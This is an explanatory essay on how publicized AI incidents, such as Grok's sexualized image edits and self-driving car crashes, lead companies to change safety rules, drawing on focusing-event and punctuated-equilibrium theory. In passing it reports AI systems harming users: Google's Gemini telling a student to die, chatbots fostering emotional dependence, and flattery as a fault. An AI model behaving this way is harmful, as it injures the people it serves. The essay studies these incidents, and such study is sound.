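# How publicized AI incidents change company safety policies

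## What are focusing events and punctuated equilibrium?

AI companies often change their rules soon after one of their systems fails in public. In early January 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualized images. On January 9, xAI restricted Grok's image tools to paying subscribers, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Five days later, it announced a block on these sexualized edits for every user on X, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

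xAI came under pressure from California's attorney general, who opened an investigation, and from foreign governments, which blocked Grok or opened their own inquiries (Channels TV, *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash*, 2026). It was unclear at first whether the second change worked, because a day after the announcement The Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports that people could still make the images.

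An AI incident is an event in which someone alleges that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. The exposed company is the company behind the system. Since the 1980s, political scientists have studied a similar sequence in governments, in which harm draws attention and new rules follow, mostly after disasters such as oil spills and plane crashes. In their terms, a focusing event is a sudden, rare, harmful event that draws attention to a problem and that the public and decision-makers learn of at about the same time. Punctuated equilibrium is a pattern of long stability with short bursts of large change.

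### Kingdon's three streams

The term "focusing event" comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who interviewed people working on health and transportation policy for his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He wanted to know why government takes up some problems and leaves others alone for years. He concluded that three streams run through politics, mostly independently of one another.

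The problem stream contains the conditions that people want government to do something about. Officials learn of them from statistics, from feedback on existing programs, or from a crisis that gives the problem what Kingdon called "a little push". In the policy stream, specialists draft solutions and argue over them, whether or not anyone in power is paying attention. The politics stream covers which party governs, what interest groups want and how elected officials read the national mood. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that an opportunity for change opens when advocates can join the streams. This opportunity, called the policy window, is the short period after an event in which people can push through a change that others had blocked.

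Everyone involved knows that the window will close, so those who want change hurry, and their opponents stall until the drawbacks become visible. There is little time to invent anything, so the winning proposal is often an old one. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) gives the example of the USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The political right had wanted many of its provisions for years. Kingdon made this point by saying that focusing events need an accompaniment.

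One event is often not enough. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which policy windows opened after experience with a problem had built up, and seldom after a one-off disaster. Kingdon noticed something similar in his interviews, where all the mentions of aviation accidents came in 1979, when a DC-10 crashed in Chicago a few months after a mid-air collision over San Diego.

The Grok case fits the three streams fairly well. The problem became widely visible within days. The remedies, a paywall and a filter, were readily available to any software company. The political climate had turned against xAI by its second announcement.

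### Birkland's definition

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely to cover disasters, symbols that suddenly catch on, and even a policymaker's personal experiences. In 1997, Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, narrowed the term so that researchers could measure such events. His definition of a potential focusing event has five conditions.

- The event is sudden. Suddenness produces alarm, and it lets officials argue that nobody could have seen the event coming. DeLeo and colleagues deny the label to COVID-19 partly because the pandemic unfolded over weeks and months and experts had expected something like it.
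- It is relatively rare. Where similar events keep happening, specialists already know most of what the next one could teach them.
- It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. The second half of this condition lets in near misses. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 did no visible damage and, by all accounts, killed no one, yet it became one of the standard cases.
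- The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community of interest. A plane crash puts many deaths in one place on one day, while car accidents scatter theirs, which is why aviation produces more focusing events than driving even though flying is safer. The users of an AI system may live anywhere, so for AI incidents the community usually matters more than the place: women whose photographs strangers have altered, for example.
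- Policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. Insiders then get no head start in which to contain it. AI incidents probably meet this condition least cleanly, since a company may see a failure in its own tests or user complaints before any journalist does.

Birkland adds "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract. He calls his theory "entirely retrodictive", meaning that researchers find out how focal an event was by watching what follows. He has usually looked at the two years afterward. Many disasters meet all five conditions and change nothing. According to Birkland's later findings, summarized in Signé's *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (2026), change is more likely when the public already cares about the subject, when the causes and harms are clear, and when organized groups are ready to mobilize. The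 organization theorists Andrew Hoffman and William Ocasio have similarly asked what makes an event attract the attention of a whole industry.

In 2019 Birkland also questioned his earlier assumption that an event brings its causes into focus and so narrows the debate. After the 1999 Columbine school shooting, journalists and members of Congress blamed guns, video games, lax parenting and small school budgets, among other things. Congress then legislated on the two matters within its reach, harsher penalties and money for school security. It cannot easily restrict the content of entertainment, and local governments run the schools. Congress seems to have chosen its response according to the tools it had rather than any agreed cause. A company that can quickly rewrite a filter may likewise be tempted to do so whether or not that addresses the cause.

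### Baumgartner and Jones on stability and bursts

Kingdon's streams explain how a change gets adopted, but not why so little changes the rest of the time. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones addressed that question in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), borrowing the name "punctuated equilibrium" from evolutionary biology. In *Punctuated Equilibrium*, a chapter of his textbook on policy theory, Cairney (2011) attributes the stability to a settled view of the issue and a shortage of attention.

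Baumgartner and Jones call the settled view a policy image. The small circle of officials and interest groups that shares it holds a "policy monopoly". They keep outsiders away by presenting the issue as solved, dull or too technical for anyone else. American nuclear power worked like this after the Second World War. Its image was cheap and abundant energy, and once the enthusiasm had passed, politicians left the details to the industry, the Atomic Energy Commission and a few congressional committees.

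Government leaders can deal with only one or a few issues at a time, so they leave many others to specialist groups, which work in parallel and out of public view. A group loses its monopoly on an issue when outsiders find a new audience, such as a court, another committee or the public, and persuade it to accept a different image of the issue. In the nuclear case, the new image was of a dangerous technology. Attention then brings in new participants, whose new arguments attract more attention.

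Baumgartner and Jones found that the old monopoly over American nuclear power had collapsed by 1974, five years before the Three Mile Island accident, and that the civilian nuclear option was practically dead by then. Many people believe the accident ended the industry's growth, but it came after the collapse and fixed the new image of nuclear power in the public's mind. Anyone who credits an incident with a policy change has to check what was already under way.

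Researchers can also test the theory by measuring the sizes of yearly policy changes. Baumgartner and Jones argue that governments ignore most signals and then react very strongly to a few, so they expect many tiny changes, few moderate ones and some very large ones. If governments instead responded in proportion to the information they receive, the sizes should roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with plenty of moderate changes.

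A small invented series shows the difference. Suppose that the length of an agency's rulebook changes by these percentages over twenty years:

1, 0, 1, −1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 60, 10, 0, 2, −1, 1, 0, 2, 1, 40, 1, 0

The average change is 6%, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 15 percentage points. The table compares the series with a bell curve of the same average and spread.

| Size of the yearly change, up or down | Years in the invented series | Years expected under a bell curve |
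| --- | --- | --- |
| No more than 3% | 17 | about 3 |
| Between 3% and 20% | 1 | about 13 |
| More than 20% | 2 | about 4 |

The middle of the distribution is nearly empty. The bell curve puts a couple more years in the bottom row than the series does, but most of its changes there would be much smaller. It would produce a jump of 60% or more only about once in five thousand years.

Actual budgets look much the same. Jones and Baumgartner collected roughly 3,300 yearly percentage changes in US federal budget authority, by program area, from 1947 to 2003. The most common change was an increase of about 4% after inflation. According to Cairney, a bell curve would produce 15 to 20 extreme values, but in the data the increases of more than 160% alone number 75. Other researchers have found the same basic shape in six more countries, including Britain, France and Germany.

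This is good evidence that spending changes in bursts, but it reveals little about what causes them. Cairney warns against equating a punctuation with a single event, since one event can start a process that lasts for years.

### Does the change outlast the attention?

A burst of public attention can fade without changing much. In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described this pattern as a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". First, a problem worries experts but few other people. Second, the public discovers it with alarm and feels confident that it can be fixed quickly. Third, people realize how much a real solution would require of them. Fourth, their interest declines. Fifth, another issue takes the problem's place, and it receives only occasional attention for a long time. Attention can go through this cycle even if the problem itself gets no better or worse. Social media has probably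 shortened the cycle, as Signé reports research finding that it speeds up attention and shortens its span.

Birkland accepts that interest rises and falls but argues that some events lead to lasting change. His main example is the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. The spill ended a long deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation, and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 substantially changed how the United States prevents and responds to spills. Birkland also points to aviation security, which changed worldwide after September 11.

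The two men's views are closer than this contrast suggests. Downs acknowledged that a burst of interest often creates new institutions that keep operating after the public has moved on. Both accounts rely on inertia. A statute or an agency stays in place until somebody musters the votes to remove it, so the inertia that blocked the change before the event protects it afterward. A company's rule has no such protection, and how long AI companies' rules survive is an empirical question.

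### Learning, and the appearance of it

A policy can also last without policymakers learning anything, since a government can keep a bad law for decades. DeLeo and colleagues distinguish two main kinds of learning after an event. In instrumental learning, policymakers find out whether their existing tools work and adjust them. In social learning, they rethink how they define the problem and what they think causes it.

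In Grok's case, instrumental learning would mean that engineers find which requests get past the filter and fix it. Social learning would mean that the company asks whether a public tool should alter photographs of strangers at all, rather than continuing to treat the images as misuse by some customers.

A new rule proves neither. DeLeo and colleagues note that many laws passed after disasters simply send more money to existing institutions, without closely examining whether the old policy worked. The government set up its commission of inquiry into the September 11 attacks more than a year after they happened, and the commission issued its final report in 2004. By then the Patriot Act was law and the Department of Homeland Security was operating, so neither could have drawn on the commission's findings. xAI's first response to the Grok images raises a similar doubt, because it changed who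 could use the tool and let paying subscribers keep access until the second change.

### From governments to companies

These theories all grew out of the study of government, mostly American government, but much of them should carry over to companies. Executives, like ministers, can attend to only a few things at once. Their staff often have proposals ready before there is an occasion to use them. And a company can settle on an image of a problem, for instance that a harmful output is a rare technical fault, and leave it to a small team as long as nobody outside objects. Another reason to expect the theories to carry over is that Kingdon based his streams on a theory of how organizations make choices, the "garbage can" model of Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen (1972), in which problems, solutions and participants meet more or less by accident.

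Other parts fit companies poorly. A company has no legislature, so there is no vote to win and no opposition with a right to speak. Its politics stream consists of executives, investors, staff and customers, with regulators applying pressure from outside. It also keeps no public record of its debates. DeLeo and colleagues could measure attention to epidemics by counting mentions in the *Congressional Record* over 25 years, but outsiders who study an AI company usually see a new rule and seldom the argument behind it.

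The largest difference between company policy and legislation is speed. One executive can change a company's policy overnight and reverse the change just as fast. xAI made two changes within a week, while the Oil Pollution Act passed the year after the Exxon Valdez spill. An AI company also writes the rule about its own failure, whereas Exxon did not write the Oil Pollution Act by itself. This gives the AI company an interest in how the public sees the cause.

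Despite this freedom, companies may not adjust more smoothly than governments. *Punctuated Equilibria in the Private Sector and the Stability of Market Systems* (Epp, 2015) examined the spending of more than 1,200 private firms over time and found about as much punctuation as in public budgets. Researchers in this field attribute bursts partly to friction, meaning the difficulty of getting many people to agree, and they find less extreme patterns where friction is low. Epp's explanation is that firms, like governments, decide by deliberation, so a group has to reach agreement. In three case studies, the bursts were much smaller when a market set the outcome. Spending differs from rules on what a chatbot may do, so the result transfers only loosely, but it does count against the idea that private companies naturally adapt easily.

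Organization theorists had meanwhile developed their own theory of punctuated equilibrium. In 1985 Michael Tushman and Elaine Romanelli proposed that companies spend long periods making small adjustments around a fixed strategy, and then change almost everything in a short upheaval. *Organizational Transformation as Punctuated Equilibrium* (Romanelli and Tushman, 1994) tested the theory on American minicomputer producers. A large majority of the transformations were rapid and reached most or all areas of the company's activity. Small changes in strategy, structure and the distribution of power did not add up to a transformation. Major changes in a company's environment and the arrival of a new chief executive both influenced whether it transformed.

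Later findings are more mixed. Wischnevsky and Damanpour (2005), in *Punctuated Equilibrium Model of Organizational Transformation*, repeated the test on 50 American bank holding companies between 1975 and 1995, a calmer industry, and found that sudden and gradual transformations were both common. Sudden ones were more likely after a major change in regulation or the appointment of an outside chief executive. A severe fall in performance made any kind of transformation less likely, which casts some doubt on the idea that a bad enough shock forces a company to change. Brown and Eisenhardt (1997), in *The art of continuous change*, go further and argue that many firms compete by changing all the time, so a model of long calm and sudden upheaval does not describe them.

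AI companies look more like Brown and Eisenhardt's firms than like banks. They release new models every few months and revise their rules as they go. A rule that appears a week after an incident might have appeared anyway, and the only way to tell is to know how often the company changes its rules in an ordinary week. These changes are also smaller than the ones Romanelli and Tushman studied, which remade whole companies. By their standard, a new restriction on one image tool is one of the small adjustments that fill the quiet periods.

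### Product rules and safety frameworks

The scale of a change depends partly on which kind of policy the company changes. A product rule governs what a released system may do or who may use it. Both of xAI's changes were product rules, as were the tighter limits on teenagers' questions about firearms that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, added in the fall of 2026. Those limits apply even to a question that "appears harmless" (Chen, *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*, 2026). Product rules can also restrict what users do. In October 2026, Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, barred abusive or cruel behavior toward its models. The company said the ban covers only extreme cases of repeated cruelty without any apparent purpose (CBS News, *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, 2026).

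A safety framework is a company's published policy for testing its most capable models for catastrophic risks and guarding against those risks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are the best-known examples. These policies typically list dangerous abilities, such as giving someone real help building a biological weapon, and commit the company to stronger safeguards once a model comes close to having them.

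These theories apply quite differently to product rules and safety frameworks. Product rules deal with harms that have victims, whom journalists can find and photograph. Safety frameworks deal mostly with harms that have not happened yet, so a focusing event for them would usually have to be a near miss or a warning sign. Birkland's third condition allows for such events, but the public may never notice them. Safety frameworks are easier to study in one respect, because companies publish dated versions that anyone can compare, whereas a company can change a filter without telling anyone.

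## Which AI incidents attract lasting attention?

Many events meet Birkland's five conditions and still go almost unnoticed. To find out why, researchers have compared pairs of similar events that drew very different amounts of attention.

Amber Boydstun, a political scientist, and her colleagues study media storms, sudden waves of heavy news coverage that last at least a week. *What Is a Media Storm?*, a UC Davis summary of their 2026 book, lists three ingredients. "Heat" is a dramatic event. "Fuel" is the political and cultural background that makes the story resonate, such as a debate already under way. "Oxygen" is free space in the news, plus any attention from outside it. The Swedish climate activist Greta Thunberg had 144 news stories in her peak week of 2019. Mari Copeny, who at age eight wrote to President Obama about the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, had seven in her peak week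 of 2016. By Thunberg's time, young people had become more active in politics, and world leaders amplified her message, while Flint's water looked like a local problem. These ingredients are broad enough to explain almost any outcome in hindsight, so they are probably more useful for describing storms than for predicting them.

### Attention inside an industry

Companies can ignore an event that newspapers cover heavily. *Not All Events Are Attended Equally* (Hoffman and Ocasio, 2001) examines what makes an industry pay attention, using four pairs of environmental events between 1962 and 1990. It measures the US chemical industry's attention by articles in *Chemical Week*, a trade journal, and attention outside the industry by articles in *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*.

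| Event | *Chemical Week*, articles in the first year | New York Times | Wall Street Journal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cuyahoga River fire, Cleveland (1969) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Love Canal toxic waste, Niagara Falls (1978) | 10 | 35 | 0 |
| *Burmah Agate* oil spill, Texas (1979) | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Alaska (1989) | 2 | 124 | 108 |
| First Earth Day (1970) | 3 | 31 | 5 |
| Earth Day anniversary (1990) | 6 | 33 | 2 |
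| *Silent Spring*, a book on pesticides (1962) | 10 | 21 | 4 |
| *The Limits to Growth*, a book on economic growth (1972) | 1 | 14 | 3 |

The two tankers spilled almost the same amount of oil, 10.7 and 10.8 million gallons, so the size of the harm cannot explain the difference in attention. Outside coverage was also a poor predictor of the industry's interest. The *Exxon Valdez* dominated the newspapers, but the trade magazine *Chemical Week* ran only two articles on it.

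Hoffman and Ocasio concluded that either blame from outsiders or concern about its own image could draw the chemical industry's attention to an event. When the Cuyahoga River caught fire, the local newspaper named no company and treated the fire as an embarrassment for Cleveland. At Love Canal, a neighborhood built on and around a chemical dump, reporters blamed the Hooker Chemical Company and within a week were asking about other companies' waste. Nobody blamed chemical makers for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, but *Chemical Week* covered the chemicals that crews used to break up the oil, because a failure would have reflected badly on the industry.

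Only *Silent Spring* and Love Canal held the chemical industry's attention for the whole year. In both cases the industry disputed the blame, and the accusation contradicted its view of itself as a scientific enterprise working for progress. The dispute kept attention on the subject, and after Love Canal *Chemical Week* started a monthly section on waste disposal. The student protesters of the first Earth Day also blamed chemical companies, but the industry dismissed them as uninformed and no real debate followed.

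Eight events and one trade journal are enough to suggest a theory but not to test it well. Hoffman and Ocasio also acknowledge that their evidence on image is partly circular, because they could observe the industry's worry about its image only in the articles they were trying to explain. Still, the findings give a reason to expect AI companies to react more to who gets the blame than to the volume of coverage.

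### Uber, Cruise and Tesla

Automated driving offers a good comparison, because several companies' cars have hurt people on public roads and regulators have investigated the crashes.

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died after a self-driving car hit her. The operator behind the wheel had been looking at her phone. Uber stopped its tests in every city the next day, and about a week later Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test in the state. Uber returned to public roads in Pittsburgh that December, on a much smaller scale, and sold its self-driving unit to Aurora in December 2020.

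Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and two days later the company halted its driverless cars nationwide. GM stopped funding the robotaxi program in December 2024.

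Tesla's Autopilot steers and brakes, but the driver has to keep watching the road. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. That September, Tesla announced that Autopilot would rely more on radar and lock out drivers who ignored repeated warnings, but it kept the system running. The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. It opened another in August 2021, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update with stronger warnings. By April 2024, NHTSA had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a role. It then began investigating whether the recall had worked.

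Neither severity nor suddenness can explain why Tesla responded more slowly. The woman in San Francisco lived, Autopilot crashes killed far more people than Uber's test cars did, and every crash is sudden. The first Tesla death also drew plenty of attention. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that automated-vehicle incidents in a database built from news reports rose sharply after the 2016 Tesla death and the 2018 Uber death, and returned to the usual level within 6 to 12 months each time.

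Birkland's other conditions distinguish the cases a little better. The public learned of Herzberg's death almost at once, but didn't learn of Brown's for nearly eight weeks, until NHTSA announced its investigation. Rarity may also have mattered, because Autopilot crashes were familiar by 2021.

Concealment made a difference in Cruise's case. In August 2023, after one of its taxis collided with a fire truck, the DMV asked the company only to halve its fleet. In October the DMV suspended Cruise, mainly on the grounds that its cars were unsafe and that it had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise did not at first show it the footage of the dragging. Lawyers hired by Cruise later concluded that its staff had tried to play the full video over a bad connection and then failed to mention the dragging. Concealment is not necessary for a halt, however, since Uber stopped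 testing the day after its crash without any such dispute.

The regulators' powers probably explain more. Cruise needed a permit, and California could withdraw it in a day. Tesla needed no permit for Autopilot because a human driver remained in charge, and NHTSA has to establish a safety defect before it can force a recall. Uber and Cruise could also call back their fleets, whereas Tesla had already sold its cars to the public. Autopilot helped sell those cars, so turning it off would have cost Tesla much more than a pause in testing cost Uber.

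Blame was also less settled in Tesla's case. Tesla blamed drivers for not paying attention, while critics blamed a design that let them stop paying attention. According to Hoffman and Ocasio, a dispute like this should sustain attention. It did so for years, but it did not bring quick change.

How the programs ended depended mostly on the companies' finances. Abraham and colleagues attribute Cruise's exit from the market to the October 2023 incident, but GM kept funding Cruise for another 14 months. By the time it stopped, GM had spent more than $10 billion, and it cited increasing competition and the time and money needed to grow the business. Uber sold its unit 33 months after the crash, in a year when the pandemic had reduced demand for its rides. The incidents made the programs more expensive and harder to defend. They clearly caused the halts, but it's much less clear that they ended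 the programs.

Three cases cannot separate these causes, because Uber and Cruise differed from Tesla in several ways at once.

### One event or many?

NHTSA opened its 2021 investigation after 11 crashes at scenes where emergency vehicles had stopped. This fits the idea that policy windows open after repeated events, but the research behind that idea is more cautious than DeLeo and colleagues' summary of it. O'Donovan (2017), in *An Assessment of Aggregate Focusing Events, Disaster Experience, and Policy Change*, studied when US states adopted policies to buy out flood-prone land. The results supported the traditional view that a focusing event can trigger change. O'Donovan also found that events matter in combination over the three years before a change, but this finding was exploratory.

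Repeated disasters do not guarantee better policies either. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* compared 85 countries over eight years and found that those with more disasters, or more severe ones, did not generally have better policies for reducing disaster risk. The result held after the researchers accounted for national income, hazard type and the quality of each country's initial policies.

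### Harms without an event

Some harms develop gradually, as when a person comes to depend emotionally on a chatbot over months. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence, subtle persuasion and long-term emotional problems rarely lead to an event that anyone could report. Its counts therefore probably understate these harms.

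*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four steps before a harm becomes a public incident: someone must detect it, recognize it as an AI failure, record it, and get the record to a person who will report it. Emotional dependence can go undetected because the user may enjoy the conversations. The framework's own example is a credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain postcodes. No one affected can afford to sue, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

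Public health has more experience with slow problems. DeLeo and colleagues sort crises by how quickly the signs accumulate and how long the effects last. SARS, a respiratory disease that spread in 2003, was fast and short, like a typical focusing event. COVID-19 was fast and long, and it opened several successive policy windows. Avian flu was slow and long. Cases accumulated over several years, and US officials used that time to revise emergency structures and vaccine liability rules before any pandemic arrived.

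Emotional dependence on chatbots looks most like avian flu, except that the World Health Organization published counts of flu cases, while the data on how people use chatbots is mostly held by AI companies. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Figures like this could attract some of the attention that a focusing event would, though a company that publishes them voluntarily can also stop. During COVID-19, according to DeLeo and colleagues, milestones such as 100,000 deaths seemed to attract more attention than the daily counts.

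Slow harms can also become visible through a sudden event that comes to represent them, such as a death or a lawsuit. Such an event does not always make the company more cautious. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Strong protests showed how attached some users had become to the old model, and OpenAI responded within days by restoring it for paying subscribers.

Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI, show that a harm can persist without a peak. Abraham and colleagues adjusted the number of reported deepfake incidents for public interest and the availability of the tools. The adjusted number rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of their data, but no month crossed their threshold for an outbreak. The unadjusted number did not surge until 2023. There was also no company like Uber that could be called on to act, because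 anonymous users had already copied the software thousands of times.

### Narrative numbing

Even a dramatic event may now attract less attention than before. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) argues that the overload of information, misinformation and political polarization around COVID-19 has made later events less able to draw attention. The researchers compared a year of Google searches for each of 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the pandemic. Public interest fell significantly during the pandemic and remained lower afterward.

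Six hurricanes per period is a small sample, and hurricanes vary greatly in strength and in how many people they hit. The timing alone also doesn't show that the pandemic caused the decline. Boydstun suggests instead that in recent years so many large stories have competed for space that none gets much attention. According to UC Davis, the killings of Renee Good and Alex Pretti by federal agents in Minneapolis set off a media storm, but news outlets quickly moved on.

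AI incidents also compete with other AI news for attention. The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have shrunk as a share of all AI news. If attention does pass faster, companies have more reason to wait for a story to fade. The global reaction to Grok's images in January 2026 suggests that a vivid enough case can still attract wide attention.

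### Does attention follow severity?

There is little direct evidence on whether news coverage of AI incidents tracks how serious they are. The closest test, by Abraham and colleagues, looked at frequency instead. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days, and the researchers compared those reports with news-based incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The monthly numbers had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Allowing for delays of up to six months did not produce a significant correlation.

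The low correlation is weaker evidence of bad judgment by journalists than it first appears. The state counts a scraped bumper and a serious injury as one collision each, so even the coverage of a newspaper that sensibly reported only serious collisions would correlate weakly with the state's count. The news series also included Tesla crashes, which are not in the state's reports on self-driving tests. Still, the comparison shows that a rise in news stories does not reliably indicate a rise in crashes.

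Attention to diseases is similarly uneven. DeLeo and colleagues found that cases of avian flu, which never infected more than 120 people a year, had a statistically significant effect on how often the *Congressional Record* mentioned emerging diseases, but cases of swine flu, which made hundreds of thousands of people sick in 2009, had no such effect. Avian flu was much deadlier per case, so Congress may have been reacting to the harm it could do if it spread.

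*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that, when covering AI, journalists focus more than researchers do on tangible effects on society, such as misuse, misinformation and economic harm, and less on technical failures. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorted news coverage into 14 themes and found that some were gaining share, some came and went, and others were declining.

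Companies' own attention is more uneven, at least in what they tell investors. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the risks the companies involved had disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, which include errors and attacks, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to democracy or to the information people rely on.

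Two incidents from November 2024 involving Alphabet, Google's parent company, illustrate the gap. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet's filings warned of the first type of harm before and after the incident, but never of the second. The law requires companies to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important, so the filings are an imperfect guide to what executives worry about. But they fit Hoffman and Ocasio's finding about blame, since a harm spread across a society has no single victim who can hold a company to account.

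### Vivid harms and grave ones

Critics can therefore object that publicity draws safety work toward harms that are easy to picture and away from worse ones. Engineers might spend a month on one notorious output while a less publicized fault hurts more people. *Defocusing Disasters?* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) describes a similar problem in a model of climate policy. In the model, a disaster makes people see more value in preventing climate change, and they tend to overreact to recent events. But the disaster also destroys economic output and forces the government to pay for rebuilding, which leaves less money for prevention.

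A vivid case can expose a general fault. After Love Canal, *Chemical Week* told its readers that something similar was unlikely to happen elsewhere in the country. But there turned out to be thousands of abandoned waste sites, and in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which made companies responsible for cleaning them up. The Tempe crash exposed a fault that endangered anyone who crossed a street outside a crosswalk. Federal investigators found that Uber's software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, partly because its designers had not allowed for people crossing there.

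This reply holds only if someone finds and fixes the general fault. After Joshua Brown's death, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that carmakers prevent drivers from using systems like Autopilot on roads those systems were not designed for. The board investigates accidents but cannot order changes, and Tesla did not adopt the recommendation. In March 2019, Jeremy Banner died when his Tesla, also on Autopilot, drove under a truck crossing a Florida highway.

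## How does public attention change a company's rules?

Tesla could decline the safety board's recommendation because the board had no power to enforce it. Journalists and angry users have no formal power over a company either. Their attention changes a rule only when someone at the company decides to change it, or when a court or regulator requires the change.

### The usual order of responses

After a public failure, companies tend to respond in roughly this order:

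1. A statement. The company admits the problem, disputes it or promises to look into it.
2. An emergency stop. It switches the feature off or goes back to an earlier version.
3. A narrow block. It adds a filter, or an instruction to the model, against the behavior in the news.
4. Retraining. It changes how it trains the model, so that the behavior becomes less likely in the first place.
5. A new test before release. It checks later models for the same fault.
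6. A change in who decides. It gives someone the authority to hold back a launch over this kind of fault.

Few companies take all six steps, and the order varies. Uber went almost straight to the second step, while xAI tried a paywall and then a narrow block.

The first three steps can be done within hours. A statement needs approval from only a few people. A stop is quick if the company has kept the previous version, and a narrow block may be a few sentences in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. Retraining takes much longer. Engineers have to collect examples, decide how to grade them and rerun the other tests, because fixing one behavior can make another worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on a new model, acknowledges that system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's answers less than further training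 does.

A new test is slow to adopt because people first have to agree on what counts as the fault and how much of it is too much, which is harder for flattery than for a car crash. A test that can stop a release may also delay every later product. The managers whose products would be delayed usually have a say in whether to adopt the test, and press coverage has often faded by the time they discuss it.

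A company's first statement about an incident can affect how quickly the rest of its response follows. According to Timothy Coombs's theory of crisis communication, companies deny a problem, play it down, or apologize and compensate, depending on how much responsibility the public assigns to them. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) argues that denial can prolong the harm because it delays information that regulators, courts and the public need before they can act. The paper also warns that a response reported in the news may be only an announcement, so the report does not prove that the company carried it out.

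### Who applies the pressure

Users usually react first. They post screenshots, give bad ratings or cancel, and the company can see this in its own data within a day or two. But users do not always want more caution. In its release announcement *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI credited user feedback for a version of ChatGPT's most-used model that adds fewer caveats and refuses less often.

Business customers build products and routines around a model, so they have a strong interest in advance notice of changes. When OpenAI retired its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in early 2026, business and education customers could keep using it in Custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular job) for seven weeks longer than everyone else. Large customers can also complain in private, so outsiders rarely learn whether they asked for a safety change.

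Investors can react within hours. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in one day after an advertisement for Google's new chatbot, Bard, contained a factual error about a space telescope. A loss like that gives managers a reason to act but little idea of which rule to change.

Staff often know about a fault before the public does, and publicity makes it harder for managers to overrule them. In 2018, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage after thousands of its employees signed a letter against the work.

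Only courts and regulators can compel a change. They are usually slow, because they have to establish the facts and show that someone broke the law, but a regulator with emergency powers can act within days or weeks, as California did with Cruise.

### Forty campaigns against algorithms

Critics sometimes want a company or government to abandon a system altogether. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 such campaigns against systems used in policing, welfare, hiring, housing, social media and other fields. By the time of the study, owners had abandoned 24 of the systems in at least one place and were still using the other 16.

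The 60% figure is not a success rate for all such campaigns, because the researchers chose cases for variety and for the amount of public documentation. Campaigns that nobody noticed leave little documentation.

They divide the process into six phases, which can overlap, repeat or drop out:

- Discovery. Critics learn that a system exists or that it does harm. Pittsburgh tried out predictive policing for more than a year before a public report revealed it.
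- Diagnosis. They gather evidence, by testing the system's outputs or by finding out who made which design decisions.
- Dissemination. They take the evidence to a wider audience, through the press, social media or street protests.
- Dialogue. The owner answers, sometimes after months or years of silence.
- Decision. The owner repairs the system, leaves it alone or abandons it, or the law forces its abandonment.
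- Death. The owner winds the system down and deals, or fails to deal, with the people it harmed.

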